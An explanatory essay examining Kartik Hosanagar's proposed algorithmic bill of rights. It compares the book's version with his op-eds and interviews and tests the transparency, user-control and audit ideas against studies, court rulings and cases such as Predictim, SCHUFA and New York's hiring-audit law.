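# Kartik Hosanagar's Algorithmic Bill of Rights: Transparency, User Control and Audits

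## What Hosanagar proposed, and how the list changed between the book and the op-eds

An algorithmic bill of rights is a list of protections for people affected by automated decisions, such as loan applicants, defendants in court or readers of a news feed. Kartik Hosanagar, who teaches technology and digital business at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, proposed one in *A Human's Guide to Machine Intelligence*, which Viking published on 12 March 2019. He has studied algorithms for more than a decade, including those that recommend products on Amazon and films on Netflix.

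Hosanagar's list has four main provisions, which he calls pillars. Two concern transparency, one gives users some control, and the last places a responsibility on them. In op-eds and interviews he also called for audits, sometimes as a pillar and sometimes as a separate demand, so accounts of the bill's contents vary.

### Nature, nurture and scale

Hosanagar set out to explain what makes algorithms behave in unpredictable, biased or harmful ways, when people should use them given that risk, and how individuals and society can shape their effects (Wharton Executive Education, 2019). The bill of rights addresses the last question, but it depends heavily on his answer to the first.

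Hosanagar drew that answer from a comparison of two chatbots, which he described to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal. Microsoft built Xiaoice for young people in China, where it gathered about 40 million followers, and then launched a similar bot, Tay, on Twitter. Tay was posting racist and sexist messages within an hour, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. Hosanagar attributed much of the difference to what the bots learned from. Xiaoice imitated how people converse, while Tay imitated the people talking to it, many of whom were trying to trip it up.

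He generalised this with an analogy from psychology. An algorithm's "nature" is the code an engineer writes, and its "nurture" is the data it learns from. On the day the book came out, he told VentureBeat that ten or fifteen years earlier, engineers wrote nearly all of the logic themselves. Those programs were predictable, but they did badly at tasks like driving, where nobody can write down all the rules. In machine learning, the engineer supplies past examples as training data, and the system works out rules from them. It does better at hard tasks, but its behaviour is harder to predict.

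A system that learns this way can pick up a prejudice that nobody programmed into it. Hosanagar often uses the example of résumé screening. A company gives the system records of everyone who applied, whom it hired and whom it later promoted, and has it predict whom to interview next. If the company's managers turned down women more often in the past, the records contain that pattern and the system reproduces it. Amazon found a gender bias in a screening tool it was testing and decided not to use the tool. Hosanagar said in TechTarget's *How to address the hidden risks of algorithmic decision making* that people who hear of such cases ask him what kind of engineer would program that. He thinks they misunderstand how the systems work.

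Hosanagar emphasizes the data side of this account. He told VentureBeat that "all these biases and problems" lie in the data sets, and gave that as his reason for wanting transparency about data. His own examples suggest that this is too strong, because they include a bias towards popular items that comes from the engineers' choice of design. In his research he compared two kinds of recommendation system. One, like Amazon's, suggests what other buyers bought, so it favors items that are already popular. The other, like the music service Pandora's, describes each song by more than 150 attributes and looks for similar songs, so it is better at finding obscure ones.

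Facebook's trending news went wrong for a different reason. After critics accused its human editors of favouring left-leaning stories, the company used an algorithm to select stories instead, tested it for political bias and found none. It had not tested for false news, which the algorithm then circulated. A description of the training data would probably not have exposed either problem. Somebody would have had to examine the design and the outputs, which may be why Hosanagar kept including audits in his accounts of the bill.

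Hosanagar worries most about scale. He told Knowledge at Wharton that a prejudiced judge affects perhaps 200 or 300 people, whereas an algorithm used in every courtroom in a country could affect hundreds of thousands or even millions. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that risk-scoring software in American courts was twice as likely to predict future crime falsely for a black defendant as for a white one. Hosanagar still wants courts and companies to use algorithms, but with checks on them. He thinks algorithms are on average less biased than people, and that their bias is easier to correct in the long run.

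### The Constitution and the ACM

The name comes from the US Bill of Rights. As Hosanagar explained in an interview that Wharton posted in May 2019, the founders feared that the federal government they were setting up would be too powerful, and they added the Bill of Rights to protect citizens from it. He puts technology companies in the government's place. (Nelson and Lander, in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, later drew the same comparison, with powerful technologies as the thing to guard against.)

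This explains his motive better than how the bill would work. The constitutional amendments bind the government, and courts can strike down what violates them, whereas Hosanagar's bill has no force until a legislature enacts it or a company adopts it. When TechTarget's interviewer asked which he had in mind, he said he hoped that the large technology companies would adopt something like it, audit their own compliance and publish the reports. He saw regulation as the more formal route, possibly with an algorithmic safety board to oversee companies, but worried that regulators could go overboard.

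For the content of the list there is a more recent model. On 12 January 2017 the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists, issued seven principles in the ACM US Public Policy Council's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). They are:

- awareness of possible biases and of the harm they can do;
- access and redress for people whom an algorithm's decisions harm;
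- accountability of institutions for their algorithms' decisions, even when nobody can explain the results in detail;
- explanation of procedures and of specific decisions;
- data provenance, a description of how the builders collected the training data;
- auditability, meaning records that allow an investigation where someone suspects harm;
- validation and testing, including routine tests for discrimination.

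Stuart Shapiro, the council's chair, said in ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017) that following the principles could not guarantee unbiased algorithms but would keep professionals alert to possible bias. According to Matthews (2019), in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, ACM's European council also endorsed the principles, whose purpose is to make human oversight possible.

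Hosanagar discusses the seven principles in the book before he gives his own list, and at least one reader confused the two. The reviewer for getAbstract, a book-summary service, presents awareness, redress and accountability as Hosanagar's guiding principles. The reviewer also reports Hosanagar's view that the principles are laudable but need enforcement to mean anything.

Three of Hosanagar's four pillars have a counterpart in the ACM statement, and in places the wording is close. The ACM council wanted explanations of "the procedures followed by the algorithm", and Hosanagar wants an explanation of "the procedures used by the algorithms". He changed who receives the information and who has the duty of awareness. The council asked builders to maintain a description of how they collected their data, but accepted that privacy, trade secrets or the risk of gaming could justify showing the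 data only to qualified people. Hosanagar would give a description to anyone the algorithm's decisions affect. The council also spread the duty of awareness across owners, designers, builders and users, whereas his list places it on users.

Hosanagar's book also omits separate pillars for redress, accountability, auditability and testing. A person wrongly refused a loan could learn what data and procedures led to the refusal, but the list includes no right to have the decision reviewed. User control, the only pillar with no direct precedent in the ACM statement, might partly fill that gap, depending on how much control it gives and to whom.

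### The four pillars as the book has them

1. Data transparency. People whom an automated decision affects should have "a right to a description of the data used to train" the algorithm, and to details of how its makers collected that data. Kirkus Reviews (2019) quotes the clause.
2. Explanation of procedure. They should also have a right to "an explanation regarding the procedures used by the algorithms", a phrase that the reviewer for Publishers Weekly (2018) picked out.
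3. User control. Users should have some level of control over the way algorithms work.
4. User responsibility. Users have "the responsibility to be aware of the unanticipated consequences of automated decision-making".

The wording of the last two follows Hosanagar's *Fast Company* op-ed, as summarised in Wharton Human-AI Research's *We need an algorithmic bill of rights before algorithms do us wrong*. The summary misleadingly reads as though the machine-learning researcher Michael Kearns had drawn up the four pillars. Penn Today's notice of the same op-ed names Hosanagar as its writer, and Hosanagar elsewhere presents the list as his own.

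Kirkus's reviewer considered the bill the most useful part of the book. Publishers Weekly's reviewer found it well-intentioned but impractical, because putting training data and procedures into a form the average person can follow would be "a daunting task". That objection applies only to the two transparency pillars.

### What moved between versions

Hosanagar restated the list many times around the book's publication. Besides the *Fast Company* op-ed, he wrote *The Ethics of AI and Automated Decisions* for Indiaspora, an Indian diaspora organisation, and *AI Assistants or Digital Despots?* for the *Pennsylvania Gazette*, the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine. He also went through the list in interviews with The Verge (*A technology expert gives four suggestions on how to rein in algorithms*), The Philadelphia Inquirer (*In new book, Wharton prof shows how Facebook, Amazon, and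 Netflix algorithms...*), VentureBeat, TechTarget and Knowledge at Wharton.

| Version | Transparency | User control | Audits | User responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The book | Two pillars | Pillar | Not on the list | Fourth pillar |
| *Fast Company* op-ed | Two pillars | Pillar | Not on the list | Fourth pillar |
| Indiaspora | One merged pillar | Pillar | Third pillar | Fourth pillar |
| The Verge | Two pillars | Pillar, as a feedback loop | A remark under transparency | Last pillar, as votes and spending |
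| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Data and decisions | Pillar, as a human in the loop | No mention | Last pillar |
| VentureBeat | Two pillars | Pillar | A further demand | Advice outside the list |
| Knowledge at Wharton | One pillar | Pillar | A further demand | Advice outside the list |
| Hosanagar's *Gazette* essay | One pillar | Pillar | A requirement on companies | Only a call for users to "demand better" |
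| TechTarget | Pillar | Pillar | A step for companies to take | No mention |

In the book, the fourth pillar is a duty of users. Hosanagar told the Inquirer that the last pillar "is not a right so much as it is a responsibility". He said that people use algorithms passively, without noticing how this changes their own decisions or decisions about others, and that firms should help them notice. An account of the bill in which the fourth pillar makes companies responsible, through audits, therefore gets the book wrong.

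The mistake is easy to make. Hosanagar told The Verge that the user responsibility pillar means people need to "take responsibility for how users are impacted". That sounds like an instruction to developers, but he goes on to talk about how people vote and spend their money. In the Indiaspora article, audits and user responsibility are the last two pillars. The two transparency rights share one pillar there, so the total is still four.

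Hosanagar arranged his proposals differently in interviews with VentureBeat and Knowledge at Wharton. He first told both interviewers that consumers have some power through their knowledge, votes and dollars, then presented the bill as a set of protections that others owe them. This arrangement is arguably tidier, because the US Bill of Rights lays no duties on citizens, and a duty to be aware of consequences seems out of place in a document meant to protect people from more powerful organisations. He also added audits to the protections. He described them to VentureBeat as "another one that I've been pushing for", and limited the demand to large companies and socially important uses.

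The versions of the list that include audits are stronger, because everything in the book's version depends on an individual reading a description, questioning an explanation or pressing a button. An applicant who learns why a lender refused her still cannot tell whether the lender refuses people like her more often than others. Someone has to look at all the decisions together to find that out. Hosanagar makes much the same point in his *Gazette* essay, arguing that companies unwilling to pay for individual explanations should at least check whether they consistently reject members of a certain group.

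User control appears in every version, but its extent varies widely, from letting a Facebook user flag a post as false news with two clicks to letting a passenger intervene when a driverless car makes a choice she dislikes. The *Gazette* essay also shows that "user" is ambiguous. Hosanagar had tried Predictim, a start-up that scanned babysitters' social media posts and scored the sitters from 1 to 5 for things like bullying and signs of drug abuse. He was the user, as the parent doing the hiring, so a right of control limited to users would not help the sitter, who would live with the score. He asks how she could understand or contest it.

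The transparency rights also changed, though less visibly. The book's clause concerns training data, the past examples from which a system learned. In the interviews, Hosanagar talks mostly about the data a company uses to judge a particular person, such as a job applicant's tweets, and he wants firms to begin by telling people that an algorithm made the decision. From a description of the training data, an applicant might learn that a résumé screener was trained on a company's mostly male hires, but not whether it had used her tweets.

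The meaning of "explanation" changes in a similar way. In the book, it covers the algorithm's general procedures. In the Indiaspora article, it covers the factors and their weights in "making a final decision", and in his comments to VentureBeat, it covers the three or four factors that led to a particular refusal of credit. The ACM council had asked for explanations of both general procedures and specific decisions. Hosanagar switches between the two without noting the difference, though a company could write the general explanation once but would have to write a new specific one for every applicant who asked.

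## The right to know what data and which factors were used

"Transparency" about an automated decision can mean telling people that an algorithm made it, describing the data it used, giving the main factors and their weights, or publishing the source code. Hosanagar wants companies to do all of these except publish the code.

### A refused mortgage

His example in the interview with The Verge was a mortgage. Suppose that a bank turns down a woman's application. Depending on which kind of transparency applies, the bank would tell her something like this:

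- Notice: a computer program made the decision. Hosanagar pointed out that rejected applicants often don't know even this. (The White House Blueprint later made notice one of its principles.)
- Data: the program looked at her income, debts, employment history and address, and it learned its rules from ten years of the bank's own loans.
- Factors and weights: her address counted against her more than anything else, including her employment history.
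- Source code: several thousand lines that she probably can't read.

Knowing how much weight each factor carried gives a mortgage applicant grounds to challenge a decision. Every mortgage form asks for an address, so she would learn little from seeing it on a list of inputs. If she knows that it outweighed her employment history, she can ask why. Address correlates with race in the United States, so a program that never sees an applicant's race can still treat black and white applicants differently. Hosanagar argues that people who know which variables a lender uses can protest against one like address. The description of the training data might also suggest that the program learned to rely on address from the decisions of staff who used to avoid lending in black neighbourhoods.

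She would still have only a suspicion. The program might give weight to her address because house prices are falling in her area, which matters to a bank that may have to sell the house. Only an audit of many applications would show whether she was right. Removing the address might not help much, since other variables can carry some of the same information.

Hosanagar gave The Verge three reasons for leaving out the source code. Publishing it would violate the company's intellectual property, it would not reveal much about the algorithm, and the detail would overwhelm users. The second reason is the best one for machine learning. A machine learning program gets its rules from data, so our applicant could read every line of the code and not discover that her address mattered. The intellectual property argument is weaker, because it also counts against disclosing the weights, which Hosanagar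 wants companies to do. A rival bank would probably be at least as interested in the weights as in the code.

### Predictim

Hosanagar's real-world example is Predictim, a start-up that scored babysitters based on their social media posts. In his *Gazette* essay, he asked about its inputs (how the algorithm works), its performance (how well it works) and its outputs (how it communicates with its users).

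He had to work out the inputs from what he called telltale signs. The software apparently read each word of a post, then used a neural network, a type of machine-learning model, to classify whether the post was bullying, drug-related, and so on. He doubted that it could tell someone describing a cocaine binge from someone describing *Narcos*, a television series about the drug trade. The company offered no evidence that people who swear online make less reliable babysitters, and the sitter got no explanation of her score.

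Predictim's chief executive, Sal Parsa, denied that the system was a black box. According to CBS News' *AI babysitting service Predictim vows to stay online after being blocked*, he said that the company combined its technology with other models to make the results explainable. He also said that a trained analyst reviewed every scan that came out as medium or high risk, and that parents saw examples of what had triggered the flag. If he was right, Hosanagar went too far in writing that tools like Predictim "offer no explanations". But Parsa described explanations given only to parents, although the sitter was the one who needed them.

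It isn't clear that the babysitter would have known about the scan. Hosanagar gathered from parents' descriptions that they could start one with a name, a city and an email address, but Privacy International's *Predictim offers US parents risk analysis of babysitters* reported that applicants had to give broad access to their accounts.

Hosanagar's own list has a gap on the question of performance. Under his transparency pillars, a sitter could learn that Predictim had read her tweets and given heavy weight to swearing, but she could not demand evidence that swearing has anything to do with looking after children, which is arguably the first thing she would want to know. The ACM's principle of validation and testing comes closer to giving her that evidence.

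Predictim's closure had little to do with transparency. The company paused its launch after the press criticized it, mostly over privacy, and Facebook and Twitter cut off its access to their data. Twitter's rules forbid using its data for background checks.

### How much explanation people want

Hosanagar also argued that full disclosure can reduce trust. He and Vivian Jair, also of the University of Pennsylvania, had made the same argument in a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article. WARC, a marketing information service, summarised their advice as giving users "basic insights on the factors driving algorithmic decisions" and regulators much fuller information. Their main evidence was an experiment by René Kizilcec, a Stanford doctoral student.

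The idea for it came from a large class that Clifford Nass taught at Stanford. Some students noticed that they had lower homework grades than classmates whose work a different teaching assistant had marked. The instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, which calmed them down. Then he released the original and the adjusted grades, and they were upset again. (In WARC's version the complaints came as soon as he explained the method. Kizilcec, who was in the class, has the explanation going down well and the numbers causing the trouble.)

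In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec tested three levels of transparency in a Coursera course where students graded one another's essays and an algorithm adjusted the results for harsh or lenient graders. He analysed 103 students, each randomly assigned to one level. At the low level, 39 students saw one sentence giving their grade. At the medium level, 34 also read a short paragraph on how the algorithm corrected for graders' bias and accuracy. At the high level, 30 got that paragraph plus the raw grades from their peers and the adjustments that produced the final grade.

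The students then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted a student's expectations as violated if she had graded her own essay more than two points higher than the grade she received.

| Mean trust (0–6) | Low transparency | Medium | High |
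|---|---|---|---|
| Grade well below the student's own | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Other students | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

When students received one sentence of information, the disappointed ones trusted the system much less than the others did. This gap disappeared when students received the explanation, but returned when they received the raw grades.

Hosanagar's accounts of this result differ slightly. He told The Verge that trust in the fully informed group was "back down to the same level" as in the group that learned almost nothing, whereas WARC's summary of the 2018 article describes it as "equal to or lower". Among disappointed students, the fully informed group's average was lower by a quarter of a point. But Kizilcec did not report a test of that difference, which is small compared with the variation between students, so "about the same" is the safer reading. Both versions are true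 only of disappointed students, a condition Hosanagar left out when he spoke to The Verge. The omission does little harm to his argument, because people who ask why a bank refused them are usually disappointed too.

A bigger problem is that the experiment supports the general explanation in Hosanagar's book better than the individual one he usually describes in interviews. Students at the medium level got a general account of the procedure. Those at the high level saw their own data and what the algorithm had done with it, which is close to what Hosanagar wants a refused borrower to see. He said that they got "all of the information on how the algorithm worked", but they didn't see the code or the full model.

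The benefit of the medium level is also less certain than it looks. Kizilcec compared disappointed students with the others at each level, but did not report a direct test of whether the explanation raised trust among the disappointed. Lower trust among the other students accounted for about two fifths of the closing of the gap, though he found no reliable change in that group. His explanation also presented the algorithm as a correction for bias, which he thought might be necessary for a good response. A bank can't expect the same response if it has to admit that its algorithm relied on an address.

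Kizilcec listed the small sample and the reliance on students' own reports as limitations. Later work gives more reason to be cautious about assuming that there is a single right amount of explanation. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied a working emotion-detection system. In their exploratory first study, transparency led some participants to think the system was more accurate and others to think it was less accurate.

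I think a better test of this right is whether people understand a decision well enough to spot a mistake and challenge it, rather than whether they trust it. Trust is a reasonable goal for someone designing a grading page, but a borrower who learns that she was turned down because of her address ought to trust the bank less, and if she does, the explanation has worked. Kizilcec's study offers limited evidence about understanding, since students rated their own understanding higher at the medium level of transparency than at the high one. That is a better argument for short explanations than any finding about trust.

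### What European law already requires

European law ties explanation to the ability to challenge a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. It was unclear what this meant in practice until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

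A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its assessment, it gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It claimed that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert thought she should also get a list of scores the company had produced by the same method over a year, so that she could check its answer.

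The European court, by contrast, held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. The company also could not refuse by saying that its system was too complicated to explain. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The court found that an Austrian rule generally denying access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

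This is close to Hosanagar's position, but the judges' reasoning was sounder. They thought an algorithm was a poor explanation because people can't understand it, and they did not treat trade secrecy as decisive. They also said the purpose of the explanation is to let people exercise their GDPR rights to give their point of view and contest the decision, two rights missing from Hosanagar's list.

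Hosanagar's proposal is broader in other respects. The GDPR right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The court had already extended this right in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, by treating a credit score as a decision where it largely determines whether someone gets a contract. Even so, a loan refusal would probably fall outside the rule if a bank officer seriously weighed a program's advice before making it, while Hosanagar would cover anyone affected by the decision. The ruling in CK's case deals with CK's own data and does not mention training data, so it has no counterpart to the first pillar in Hosanagar's book.

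The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives borrowers a right to human intervention and a "clear and comprehensible explanation" when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. This is wider than the GDPR because the assessment only has to involve automated processing. National rules under the directive apply from 20 November 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's summary.

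### Can anyone produce an explanation that people can follow?

The reviewer for Publishers Weekly doubted that companies could make such descriptions accessible to the average person. David Meyer, reviewing the book for getAbstract, complained that Hosanagar never shows how anyone would produce them. Meyer is right about the book. In his *Gazette* essay, Hosanagar concedes that some of the best-performing models are the most opaque, and says only that researchers are working on the problem.

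To show which factors affected a decision, a lender can run the application again with a higher income or a different address and report what changes. This is one of at least two methods, and the European court suggested it. It doesn't require anyone to understand the inside of a model, but the lender would have to choose which changes to report and might leave out the embarrassing ones.

The other way is to use a simpler model. SCHUFA, which holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, now offers a score that adds up points for twelve criteria to give a total between 100 and 999. A person with no payment problems gets 264 points for that alone, according to PwC Legal, which also says the previous method used about 250 data points. The new score answers Publishers Weekly fairly well, at least for credit, because anyone who can add can follow the calculation.

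*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses complaints about the new SCHUFA score that advice centres received between March and May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts objected to his score of 695. Others saw their rating fall from "outstanding" to "acceptable" when the system changed and could not find out why. The points explain the new score but not the drop from the old one, and the two scores are not directly comparable. Some people who asked SCHUFA got a general answer or none at all. Another man wanted to correct the recorded age of his address, but SCHUFA required an official certificate that he had to pay for.

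Advisers picked these cases because they were striking, and vzbv warns that they don't show how common such problems are. They do illustrate how people use the information. One complainant asked what his home had to do with his finances. Hosanagar imagined nearly the same protest, although the criterion here is how long someone has lived at an address, not where it is. The complainant could ask because SCHUFA had disclosed the criterion, but no one was obliged to give him a good answer.

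Disclosure about the score may also fail to explain the decision. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?* reported that around 25 per cent of companies had moved from its old industry scores to the new one, with about half expected to have done so by the end of 2026. A customer could therefore study the twelve criteria behind her new score and then lose a contract because of a different score.

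Legislators can also forbid a factor. In February 2026 Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, objected to a draft law that would have banned all use of address data in credit scoring. Such a ban spares applicants from having to discover the problem and protest individually, but somebody has to know that the factor matters before parliament can ban it.

### Gaming

Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command, made a different objection in *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, published in The Regulatory Review in June 2026. He argued that people who know the criteria can work on meeting them instead of improving what they are supposed to measure. One industry works to raise people's credit scores without making them better borrowers, and another to raise web pages' search rankings without making the pages more informative. He thinks companies should disclose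 such details to regulators alone when three conditions hold: people have strong incentives to game the system, they have the technical ability to work out how inputs affect the result, and the measure differs from the goal.

Talbert accepts that people should know that an algorithm was involved and what general categories of information it used, and that they need meaningful recourse. He objects to disclosing detailed criteria and weights, which the mortgage applicant needed. Hosanagar and Jair had already raised the risk of gaming in 2018, and they proposed high transparency for regulators and a medium amount for users, which is close to his position.

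Companies may exaggerate the danger that people will game a disclosed algorithm. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019), a law paper, challenges the common assumption that a risk of gaming is enough to make secrecy socially useful. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, in the journal *Management Science*, compares secret and disclosed algorithms in a mathematical model where users respond to what they know. In the model, a firm gains from disclosure under a broad set of conditions, but users are not always better off. The firm's predictions can also improve, because people invest in features that the firm values.

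The German complaints suggest why. Someone who pays her bills on time to raise her score is doing what lenders want, so nobody need worry about telling her that it counts. But some people told the advice centres that they felt unable to switch to a cheaper bank or electricity supplier in case it lowered their scores. They had learned the criteria and were adapting to them, as Talbert predicts, but at their own expense. Keeping the criteria secret would have spared them the worry, but they would still have lost points when they switched. A better remedy would be to stop scoring people on things that have so little to do with whether they pay, and people began complaining about those criteria once they could see them.

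## User control, user responsibility and independent audits

The transparency pillars give people information about an algorithm, and Hosanagar's next pillar, user control, would let them act on it. His examples of user control differ so much in strength that evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

Flagging a false post on Facebook is the weakest of the three forms of control, because the company decides what to do with the user's report. In his interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Hosanagar valued the flag because it helps the algorithm correct itself, so flagging may benefit later readers more than the user who does it. Telling a smart speaker not to listen is stronger, because the user's instruction alone is supposed to stop it from listening, but she can't tell whether it has stopped. Hosanagar noted that companies deny listening without permission while other people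 report cases of it. A passenger who can overrule a driverless car has the most control, because she can change the car's decision and see that it has changed.

In each example, the person using the product has control, so such control would not help a rejected job applicant or the babysitter whom Predictim scored.

### What people do with a little control

Hosanagar told Knowledge at Wharton that many studies show people trust algorithms less when they have little control over them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) provides some of the best evidence. Their starting point was that statistical models usually forecast better than people do, yet people tend to abandon a model once they have seen it make mistakes, even if they have also seen it beat a human.

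In the first experiment, 288 people at a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy and could get help from a statistical model. The experimenters told them that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

Among participants who had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged ones, only 32 per cent chose the model. The share was 76 per cent among those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent among those who could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. Participants with some control also made smaller errors and earned more, which Dietvorst and colleagues attribute to their greater use of the model rather than to skill at correcting it.

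The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control was necessary. The answer was very little:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process. They were also more likely to think the model was superior and to choose an algorithm again.

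Giving users a little control is useful advice for a company whose staff ignore a good forecasting model, but it is more awkward in a bill of rights. People allowed to move a forecast by up to 2 percentiles moved it by 1.33 on average, which hardly matters when the typical error is 17.5. Yet this token control raised acceptance by about 20 percentage points. A company could win acceptance for a bad algorithm in the same way. The participants also resembled the bank officer more than the borrower, because the high school students whose ranks the model was predicting had no say.

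### Feedback buttons

Evidence from platforms suggests that feedback buttons can be nearly as weak as a 2-percentile adjustment. *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a study by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, analysed YouTube recommendations recorded by more than 20,000 volunteers. Compared with a control group whose clicks sent YouTube no feedback, pressing "Dislike" prevented about 12 per cent of unwanted recommendations, "Not interested" about 11 per cent, and "Don't recommend channel" 43 per cent.

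Hosanagar offered Facebook's flag as a model of user control, but Meta, Facebook's owner, was free to change what the flag did. In the United States, user reports were one of the signals Facebook used to choose posts for independent fact-checkers, and a "false" rating from them reduced a post's reach. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the American fact-checking programme and replace it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. An American user's report can no longer send a post to a fact-checker. Writing a note arguably gives a user more of a voice than flagging a post, but Meta does not reduce a post's reach because it carries a note.

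### Knowledge, votes and dollars

In interviews, Hosanagar described the fourth pillar's duty of awareness as a power people have through their knowledge, votes and dollars. Knowledge means noticing how algorithms change the decisions people make and the decisions others make about them. He said people should vote for representatives who understand the technology and take consumer protection seriously. They should use their dollars by deciding what they won't accept from a company, such as sharing their data, and no longer doing business with a company that does it.

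VentureBeat's interviewer objected that people who leave a company like Facebook get drawn back because everyone they know is still there. Hosanagar largely agreed. He called Facebook, Google and Amazon monopolies in their own domains and said that network effects made this unavoidable. But he thought that people who uninstalled Facebook and Uber in protest had influenced both companies, even though users eventually came back. He also credited user pressure for Facebook's plans, announced that month, to encrypt messages.

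Hosanagar conceded that individual action would not be enough without regulation. But he opposed Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to break up the largest technology companies, which he thought would be costly. He preferred tighter rules and more caution about future mergers, and cited the Microsoft antitrust case, which ended with constraints on the company instead of a break-up.

His reply doesn't fully meet the objection. Uber is a poor example, because an angry rider could switch to Lyft, and a company that expects its users to return has less reason to worry when they leave. Leaving is even harder for people who were never customers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied pymetrics, a company whose software scored job applicants on how they played a set of online games. It screened applicants for 156 employers, and 42 of its models served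 more than one of them, so an applicant who avoided one employer could be screened by the same software at another.

Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4 per cent received no recommendation from the software, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below one in a thousand. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. Applicants can't put pressure on pymetrics by withholding their money, because employers pay the company.

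Hosanagar's fourth pillar also expects users to know too much. It asks them to be aware of consequences that the engineers did not anticipate, yet he told VentureBeat that it is very hard to expect individuals to keep up with the technology, and proposed teaching algorithm literacy in schools. Facebook's staff missed the false stories in trending news, even though they had far better access to the algorithm than any reader.

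### Hosanagar's audit, step by step

An audit puts that work on people with the access and training to do it. In a 2019 column for Wharton's business journal, Hosanagar compared the idea to cybersecurity audits, for which responsibility reaches the board of directors. His procedure runs as follows:

1. The company lists every machine-learning model it uses, what it uses each one for, who developed it and which manager is responsible for it.
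2. It rates the social and financial risks if each model fails, which helps decide which ones need an audit.
3. Auditors check the training data for quality and hidden bias. For a résumé screener, they would ask whether past recruiters' prejudices had shaped the records of who was hired and promoted.
4. They test the model itself. They compare it with alternatives, check that it works on data it has not seen, and use interpretability methods to find out what drives its recommendations.
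5. They examine its outputs, including its response to inputs unlike those in training. Hosanagar's example is a trading algorithm that learned in calm markets and then meets a wild one.

The auditors can be employees or outsiders, as long as they are independent of the team that built the model. Otherwise they might repeat the developers' tests and miss the same problems. Hosanagar wants them to have "a hacker's mentality" and look for ways the model could fail. He acknowledges that models bought from vendors are harder to audit, but thinks companies should hold them to the same standard.

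The precedent comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators required big banks to have their statistical models validated under a process called model risk management. Hosanagar says this has helped some banks find and correct errors. But the process mostly covers traditional models such as regressions, and often leaves out bias and interpretability. It also doesn't deal with models that keep retraining on new data.

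Hosanagar says in a note at the end that his own procedure has a similar limit. He wrote it for supervised machine learning, where a system learns from examples that come with the right answer, such as résumés marked "hired" or "not hired". He reasoned that most corporate AI was of this type in 2019. A company that now screens résumés with a general-purpose language model can still examine which applicants get through, but it can't follow the third step, because it didn't train the model and probably can't see the training data.

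### A résumé screener with 200 applicants

Suppose 120 men and 80 women apply for a job in finance, and the screening program sends 60 of the men and 24 of the women to an interview.

One of the rejected women asks why, and the company truthfully tells her that an eighteen-month gap in her employment counted against her most. A man with the same gap would have got the same answer, so the explanation gives her no sign of unequal treatment. Even if she suspects that the rule falls harder on women who took time off to have children, she can't check this from her own case.

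An auditor with all 200 results can compare the selection rates for men and women. The program selected 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American regulators, a ratio below 0.8 may call for investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. The difference here is significant, since chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 times.

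The ratio doesn't prove discrimination, because people with long gaps might do the job worse. The auditor would next remove that factor and check whether the program's predictions become less accurate. If they don't, the company has no good reason to keep using the factor.

Hosanagar's column never describes this comparison. He told Knowledge at Wharton that audits should cover bias and fairness, and the column mentions a company that tested its grading of New York rental buildings for fairness. But his written procedure places the check for bias under training data, and its check on outputs concerns unusual inputs, so a company could follow his steps and still leave out the most important test for our applicant.

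### New York's hiring law

New York City requires this comparison for certain automated hiring and promotion tools. Under Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

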